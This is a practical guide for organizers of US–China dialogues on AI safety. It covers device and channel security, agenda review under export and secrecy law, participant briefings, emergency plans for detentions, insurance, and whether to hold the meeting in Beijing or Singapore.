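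Participants often switch on tools that record or summarize conversations by accident. A meeting assistant linked to one person's calendar can join a video call automatically, and some phones offer to summarize a conversation. The chair should ask everyone to turn these features off before the first speaker begins.

### One channel that both sides may use

American security advice can put Chinese colleagues at risk. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messaging such as Signal. That is sensible for two Americans, but a professor in Beijing would normally need a VPN to use Signal, and having it on the phone could raise questions during a search. Radio Free Asia's account of the MSS rules, which CISTEC summarized, suggested that police might be looking for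 people with Signal or Telegram installed.

Disappearing messages protect against someone who finds the phone later, but they can leave a Chinese scientist who has to account for foreign contacts unable to show that an exchange was harmless. The American participant's employer may also require staff to keep work messages.

It is better to ask the Chinese institution which channel its staff may use and then use only that one. This will usually be email between the institutions' official accounts. WeChat may be acceptable for arranging a taxi if the American's employer allows it, but some forbid it on work devices. Both sides should write as if both governments will read the messages, and save sensitive arguments for a session that the Chinese participants have permission to attend.

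People communicate more slowly and less openly through official channels. An official email may take days to get an answer, and participants are unlikely to use one to admit that a model failed a safety test. But a private channel gives less protection than it seems, because one searched phone can reveal both sides of the conversation. If a Chinese colleague suggests a secret channel, the American should ask whether the colleague's institution knows about it and decline if it does not.

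### After the trip

Travellers should change the password of every account they used on the trip and sign out of all other sessions. They need to do this from a different device, since a hacked phone could capture the new password. They should not connect the travel laptop to the office network or copy its files to another computer until a technician has checked the laptop.

A full reset removes the trip's data and most ordinary malicious software. It cannot undo any copying that has already happened, and it may fail to remove the most advanced spyware. A reset also destroys evidence, so if the battery drained unusually fast, an unknown app appeared or officers took the device away, the traveller should switch it off and give it to the employer's security staff without wiping it. The same applies if an investigation has begun in either country, because deleting data at that point may be a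 crime.

The US counter-intelligence centre advises travellers to assume that a device has been copied if customs officers examined it or if someone searched the hotel room while it was there. The people whose messages were on it may then be in danger too. A text message saying "they have seen our chat" could alarm a Chinese colleague and give investigators another message to ask about. The traveller should speak to the dialogue's organizers first, because they may be able to warn the colleague in person or through the Chinese institution.

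## How do organizers brief and protect participants?

Organizers of US–China dialogues often publish who met and what they recommended, but very little about how they protect participants. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* describes technical talks that the American science academies have held since 1988 with Chinese experts, including people from China's nuclear weapons establishment. Neither that description nor the text that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published after its October 2025 meeting in Beijing contains anything about briefings or emergency plans. Pugwash, which has brought scientists from rival states together since 1957, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety do not appear to have published such plans either.

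An organizer that publishes no emergency plan may be careless and not have one, or it may be careful and keep its plan private, because a security service could learn from it how soon colleagues would notice a disappearance.

University travel offices are more open. SUNY's *Secure Travel Guide* combines a checklist, case studies and a briefing that research-security staff can work through with travellers. The most detailed public guidance on China is the *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), which the US-China Education Trust, an American exchange organization, compiled with advice from the State Department, the FBI and several universities. It is mainly for social scientists and humanities scholars and says most short-term visitors do not need a clean device, so it doesn't fit a delegation of AI researchers and former officials. Organizers have to put together their own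 procedure from such guides, a few practitioners' accounts and the law.

### Months before: the agenda and the guest list

Organizers need to start about four months ahead, because Chinese universities approve foreign trips slowly and American lawyers need time to check names.

A lawyer reviewing an agenda should consider the answers each item could draw, because even a harmless heading like "Model evaluation" may lead to a very detailed reply. The lawyer should go through the items with a participant who knows the subject and mark where an answer would go beyond what is public or what the speaker is free to publish, which is the main test under the EAR. A Chinese lawyer or the Chinese host's secrecy office should do the same under Chinese law.

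Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that participants can discuss without leaking sensitive information. They distinguished spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems from revealing how capable a country's systems already are. Participants can easily reveal capabilities by accident, for example by mentioning which research areas a lab funds. Their lower-risk topics include outside audits, red lines, lessons from national regulation and some technical safety methods, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally. They were more cautious about methods that also make a model more useful, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests of whether a model could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive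 security information.

The list is a good starting point for an agenda, but it is not a legal test. A lab's unpublished method for detecting abnormal behaviour may be low-risk by these criteria and still be a trade secret. Lessons from national regulation could be the most dangerous topic for a Chinese adviser who helped draft the rules and knows which proposals the ministry rejected, even though they sound like the safest.

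The review should produce a one-page note, in both languages, on what participants will not discuss. Both hosts need to approve it. A note for a dialogue on advanced AI might look like this:

| Topic | Open discussion | Published material only | Not discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Who should test, and which results should stop a release | Test results and methods | Unreleased models; prompts that defeat safeguards |
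| Loss of control | Warning signs that should halt training | Past incidents | Monitoring systems that a lab keeps private |
| Computing power | How shortages affect safety work | The size of a named cluster | Chip suppliers and network design |
| Official talks | What an incident channel should do | Government statements | Either side's negotiating position |

Organizers also check every participant, institution and funder, as well as the venue and the interpreting agency, against the sanctions and export lists. They need names in Chinese characters because many Chinese people share the same name in Latin letters. The lists change, so the check is worth repeating in the final week.

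Organizers can't do these checks if the guest list arrives late. In May 1988 the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky went to Beijing hoping to start the National Academies' talks on nuclear arms control. He saw the names of the likely Chinese attendees only five days before the meeting, according to Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). In his diary he called the list "somewhat frightening" because several people on it worked directly on atomic weapons. The meeting went very well, so a late list doesn't necessarily mean bad faith. But an organizer who received the list that late today would have to postpone the technical sessions. Organizers could require names 30 days before the meeting and let anyone added later attend only the policy sessions.

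A dialogue can also lose credibility because of who funds it. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) write in *International AI safety dialogues*, their guide for organizers, that this happened to Pugwash in the United States because its funder, Cyrus Eaton, seemed biased towards communism. They recommend funding from foundations with no party ties and no strong position on either country. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

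### Visas, risk interviews and the right to refuse

Participants travelling to China for a short academic exchange usually use an F visa, which requires an invitation letter from the host. Travellers flying on to a third country can enter without a visa for up to ten days, which may cover a short institutional visit, but the US-China Education Trust found that academics disagree about using visa-free entry for organized programmes. The F visa is the better choice for a closed dialogue on AI, because the application records the real purpose of the trip and a false statement can lead to an entry ban of up to five years.

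Each traveller should then have a private interview about personal risk. The interviewer asks about citizenship and birthplace, government work and funding, relatives in China, earlier trouble there and any medicine the person could not go without for a week. Everyone should get the same interview, because interviewing only participants of Chinese descent would be insulting and, for an employer, possibly unlawful. The interviewer should write down as little as possible, because a file listing each delegate's relatives, health problems and former security clearance would be very useful to an intelligence service.

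Participants also need to be able to decline a trip without explaining why. The organizer can offer them a place at the next meeting held elsewhere, or let them contribute a published paper. Joining by video from Boston removes the physical risk, though explaining controlled technology to listeners in Beijing is still an export. Organizers should offer the video link to the whole delegation, because if only the people at higher risk use it, everyone can see who they are.

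### Weeks before: a joint briefing and a private one

Both delegations should hear the same briefing at the same time, two or three weeks before the dialogue. It covers the note on excluded topics, photographs, recording, and what each side will report to its government. If the Americans got these rules privately, the Chinese participants might reasonably wonder what else the Americans had been told.

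American participants in a May 2024 dialogue on military AI in Thailand met Pentagon officials before the talks and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Such meetings help ideas reach the government, but if participants held one before a trip to Beijing, an investigator could wrongly conclude that officials had given them instructions.

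The private briefing is for people at higher risk, such as former officials and naturalized Americans born in China. It should cover travel documents in detail. The U.S. State Department strongly encourages naturalized citizens to enter on their American passport with a Chinese visa, and says visitors must carry both at all times. The US-China Education Trust instead suggests carrying copies day to day. Chinese law requires foreigners to carry the original, so travelers should follow the State Department's advice.

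Travellers also need to know what to do if a security officer invites them to "tea". The US-China Education Trust advises them to tell their home institution the time and place beforehand, consider telling the consulate, and leave their usual phone behind. At the meeting they should answer truthfully but briefly, mention that others know where they are, and politely decline to sign any promise of secrecy. Afterwards they should write an account of the meeting. This advice is sensible for an informal invitation, but if officers say that attendance is compulsory, travellers should ask them to notify their embassy.

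The trust also warns that Chinese state media may edit an interview so that a visitor seems to endorse government policy. The simplest rule is to give no interviews during the trip.

### In the room

Participants should present only papers that are public or that their institution has cleared. Authors need to send these in early enough for both sides to check them, and confirm the clearance in writing. Speakers should not bring extra slides on a memory stick.

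Each side should provide a moderator, and either moderator should be able to stop a line of questions without giving a reason. If a Chinese engineer asks which prompts got past a lab's safeguards, a moderator can instead ask how an outside tester could tell whether safeguards were good enough, so that the lab's employee doesn't have to refuse. This also protects the engineer, because nobody has to decide whether he was curious or had been told to ask.

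Guest and colleagues recommend that organizers set clear guidelines against sharing technical specifics and choose participants who will follow those guidelines. But they do not want organizers to exaggerate the danger, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can usually publish it or present it at a conference. This is true of most professors, but lab employees often know things they are not free to publish.

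Invented scenarios can keep a discussion concrete without requiring participants to describe real weapons. The group that met in Thailand had earlier used a role-play in which one country's weapon killed a pilot from another. The countries had names such as "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the exercise showed how hard it would be to prove that an algorithm had caused the death by mistake. The official said the Chinese side realized that general principles were not enough. The law still applies when the countries' names are invented, however, and a former officer who explains exactly how "Blue-Land" would respond may reveal American plans.

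One person from each side should take unattributed notes. If the hosts want a photograph, they can take one group picture before the session and let anyone opt out. The limits on what participants may discuss also apply at meals. Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals and excursions because they build trust, but dinners are also a good opportunity to elicit sensitive information. Organizers can keep most of the benefit by arranging meals for the whole group, which also means Chinese delegates don't face an awkward choice about whether to leave their colleagues.

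### Afterwards: forms, debriefing and names

Before participants leave, the organizers should give them all the same one-page record listing the dates, venue, hosts, funders, topics, and which travel costs the organizers paid. Americans can use it for a university disclosure form or a security clearance holder's report, and Chinese professors can use it for their trip reports. If participants each write from memory, small differences between their accounts may later look like concealment.

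A private debriefing within a week gives participants a chance to mention anything odd. If the same delegate asked four people about a lab's chip supplier, the organizer should warn them all and consider whether to invite the delegate again.

Organizers differ over naming participants. Pacific Forum (2016) listed every participant in its report on a US–China nuclear dialogue, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names the people who signed its statements, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. An early Pugwash conference stressed that its meetings were "private, but not secret" (Underwood, 2009, in *Joseph Rotblat*). Guest and colleagues suggest naming only some participants and saying publicly that the list is partial. They doubt that organizers could or should hide the names from governments.

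Organizers should probably name only the participants who agree to it, although a partial list can draw attention to whoever is missing. They should ask for consent separately for the attendance list, photographs and any joint statement, because a scientist may be proud to sign a statement on red lines but not want a record of having attended a session on military AI. Participants should be able to withdraw their names until publication, since archives and news sites will keep copies after that.

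### Duties to Chinese participants

Foreign organizers can do much less for a Chinese participant who gets into trouble at home than for an American. They have no consulate to call, and their intervention may make the case look more like collusion with foreigners. They therefore need to focus on preventing harm.

Organizers should give the Chinese institution the agenda, the funder's name and the full list of foreign guests before it asks permission for anyone to attend. They should not ask Chinese guests to answer the personal risk questions by email. They need only ask through the institution whether any arrangement would cause difficulty, and accept the answer.

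Organizers should show Chinese delegates the passages based on their remarks before publishing a summary. Delegates may not be free to decline a trip their university has assigned them, but a moderator can avoid calling on them by name or pressing them for a personal view.

Chinese guests attending a meeting in the United States also need an emergency plan. Organizers should give them the number of an immigration lawyer and send someone to wait at the airport. They should also ask each guest beforehand whom to call if border officers detain them, since some will want their university to know at once and others will want to speak to their family first.

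If a Chinese participant stops answering messages after returning home, the foreign organizer should not send more. The Chinese co-host can make a discreet enquiry. The foreign organizer should generally publicize the case only if the family asks, because the family would face the consequences.

### If someone disappears

Chinese officers detained Min Zin inside an airport as he arrived and Youlin Chen at an airport as he was leaving, so check-ins should cover the border as well as the hotel. A traveller can send a message after landing, after passing immigration, each evening, and just before the flight home takes off. The messages should be ordinary, since a secret code word would look like spying if an investigator discovered it.

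The consular convention gives Chinese authorities four days to notify the embassy of a detention, so a missed check-in will often be the first warning. Most missed check-ins have an innocent cause, such as a flat battery. A plan might begin with steps that do no harm if the person turns up:

| Time after the missed check-in | What the organizer does |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Calls once and asks the other delegates |
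| 1 hour | Asks the hotel, the airline and the Chinese host |
| 2 hours | Calls the US embassy in Beijing (+86 10 8531 4000, including after hours) and the family |
| 6 hours | Contacts the lawyer on call, the employer and the insurer |
| 24 hours | Decides with the lawyer whether the other delegates should leave |
| 48 hours | Reviews with the family whether to go public |

After the first call, colleagues should not send messages about the disappearance to the missing person's phone, because an officer may be reading them. They should also keep all documents about the trip, since deleting them could look like a cover-up.

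The same person should speak to the family throughout, so that relatives don't get conflicting news from the employer, the organizer and the embassy. Consular officers need a citizen's written consent to contact relatives or friends. Travellers can sign a consent form before they leave, naming their family, employer and the organizer, though the embassy may later ask for a new form.

Only a Chinese lawyer can defend someone in a Chinese criminal court. A close relative can appoint one for a detainee, but the organizer cannot. The relative may have to prove the relationship, so travellers should leave a copy of their marriage or birth certificate at home. The organizer should find a suitable lawyer before the trip, because many commercial lawyers will not take an espionage case.

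#### When to go public

If a participant is detained, there are reasons to wait before publicizing the case. Local police may release the person after questioning, and officials find it easier to correct a mistake that hasn't become public. Publicity can also expose the detainee's Chinese contacts. But silence removes pressure on both governments, and a case can go unresolved for months.

The two current American cases do not settle the question. Chen's family waited about 20 months before going public, while Min Zin's case became public within days. The State Department designated Min Zin much faster, but his case also differed in other ways. Neither man was free by early December 2026.

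A reasonable rule is to wait 48 hours before considering publicity, unless the person's health is in danger. The family should then consider it if the authorities deny holding the person or miss the deadline for a consular visit, or if diplomats report no progress. If the detainee cannot make the decision, the family should. Any statement should include only facts that are safe to reveal, such as the invitation and the date of disappearance, and leave out the names of Chinese colleagues.

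### What insurance pays for

Ordinary travel insurance covers illness and cancelled flights. A policy may also include medical or security evacuation, but an evacuation company cannot get someone out of detention or past an exit ban. To cover detention, organizers usually need a specialist policy, often sold with kidnap insurance. The detention policy may pay for lawyers, crisis advisers, family travel and lost salary.

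An insurance policy's exclusions matter more than the amount insured. Policies commonly exclude detention for breaking local law or having the wrong visa, and China describes almost every detention as a matter of local law. Some exclude travellers in a country where they are citizens, which could leave out every Chinese delegate in China and a Chinese-born participant whose nationality Beijing disputes. Others pay only after a minimum period of detention. The organizer should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers an espionage accusation, residential surveillance and an exit ban without charges. Kidnap policies often forbid the policyholder to reveal that they exist, so only a few people should know about the cover.

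### What a wrongful detention designation changes

The 2020 Robert Levinson Act lists factors that help the Secretary of State decide whether a detention is wrongful. According to Steptoe, they include whether a country is holding the person mainly because they are American, or to win concessions from Washington. The State Department also considers whether the detention breaks local law and whether the courts are independent. The act covers permanent residents with significant ties to the United States as well as citizens, but a green card does not give American diplomats a right to visit a Chinese citizen held in China.

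After a wrongful-detention designation, the case moves to the Special Presidential Envoy for Hostage Affairs, whose office can negotiate a release. Since 2022 the law has also let the State Department help with some family travel and with medical and psychological care after release. A September 2025 executive order lets the government label a country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention" and impose sanctions, export controls or visa bans on it. The United States does not appear to have given China that label.

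Steptoe estimated that only about 1% of Americans detained abroad qualify for a wrongful-detention designation, because the government considers most arrests to be ordinary law enforcement. The firm also said that an exit ban falls outside the definition of wrongful detention, so someone stuck in a Beijing hotel cannot count on these powers. According to Steptoe, the Foley Foundation counted at least 36 hostages and wrongfully detained Americans worldwide in late 2024, who had been held for an average of 5.9 years. That average overstates the length of a typical case because it covers only people still in custody and leaves out those who came home quickly. Even so, families should plan for years of legal bills and lost income. They can ask for a designation early by giving the State Department evidence on each factor, such as the invitation letter and proof that the person's research was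 public.

### The same meeting in Beijing and in Singapore

Suppose an American think tank and a Chinese university plan a two-day, twelve-person meeting on how to test advanced AI models. The American side has an organizer, two university scientists, two frontier-lab employees and a former Pentagon official. One of the scientists was born in China, and the other works at a public university in Texas. The Chinese side has an organizer, two professors, a ministry adviser and two engineers from leading AI companies. One of the engineers needs government approval to travel abroad.

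If the meeting is in Beijing, all six Chinese participants can probably attend, but the Texan cannot go for work. If someone takes the Texan's place, the middle estimate of 1 in 10,000 per trip gives about a 1 in 1,700 chance that China detains one of the six Americans. The high estimate of 1 in 700 per trip gives about a 1 in 120 chance. The former official and the Chinese-born scientist would account for most of that risk.

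Moving the meeting to Singapore nearly removes the risk that China will detain an American, and it lets the Texan attend. But six Chinese participants must then cross a border. The professors need approval from their universities, the adviser probably needs a ministry's permission, and the engineer may be unable to come. Those who travel must account for the trip afterwards and could face an exit ban for something they said abroad.

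| Risk | Beijing | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of Americans by China | Small, but concentrated on two people | Close to zero during the meeting |
| Search of American delegates' devices by the MSS | Possible | Unlikely |
| US export controls | Apply | Apply, with an added check for Singaporean listeners |
| Chinese secrecy law | Applies to everyone | Still applies to the Chinese delegates |
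| Chinese travel approval | Not needed for foreign travel | Needed, and the engineer may be refused |
| Punishment of Chinese delegates afterwards | Possible | Possible, with exit bans for conduct abroad as an added risk |
| Elicitation | Likely enough to plan for | Likely enough to plan for |

Singapore also has its own security laws. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor, after accusing him of working with a foreign government to influence Singapore's policy. He denied it, and Singapore did not name the government. Like Switzerland, Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States. Travellers should fly direct, because a stop in Hong Kong exposes them to its password rule and security laws. Under those laws, police can hold someone for up to 16 days without charge, according to Lehigh University's *Security Considerations for Travel to or Through Hong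 Kong*.

Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland as neutral ground, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group has met in neutral countries. Splitting the meeting may be the best plan for these twelve people. The policy discussion could be in Singapore, without the engineer. Later, two Americans with little government background could go to Beijing to discuss published testing methods with both engineers. This costs more and loses some of the conversation between engineers and policy experts, but it lets the people at highest risk stay out of China and still includes the engineer.

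### Do precautions signal distrust and empty the talks?

Some participants object that a dialogue can hardly build trust when it involves lawyers, excludes topics and keeps phones outside the room. They also fear that people will repeat published papers to each other. The concern about trust has some merit, since Guest and colleagues consider high-trust relationships important to a successful dialogue.

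David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue told Brookings that it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Its unofficial status lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and thought an intelligence report might get their message to Beijing faster. Accepting surveillance works for messages the Americans want to send, but it does not protect a lab's secrets or a Chinese colleague.

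Guarded talks have produced results. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams wrote a shared glossary of AI terms and found that both sides wanted humans to control nuclear launch decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024, according to Brookings (2025). It is unclear how much the dialogue contributed to their agreement, because officials in both countries had their own reasons to agree. The glossary is better evidence that guarded talks can produce substantive work. Chinese and American scientists are now writing a similar one for cybersecurity, according to the National Academies' *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*.

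The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on an unofficial nuclear dialogue with China. According to CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the dialogue stopped in 2019 after Chinese participation declined and Americans grew frustrated that Beijing would not agree to official talks. Neither reason has much to do with security precautions.

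Rules that keep names out of notes and phones out of the room help participants speak candidly. The former official recalled a Chinese participant who proposed a 75% safety level for weapons and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". He may have been joking, but the Americans learned how far apart the two sides were, and he is unlikely to have said it if he was being recorded. Restrictions on content, however, limit candour. A lab employee who cannot explain why an unreleased model failed a test is withholding what the other side may most need to know, and a moderator cannot make up for that. Organizers can at least keep the list of excluded topics short and apply every rule to both delegations.
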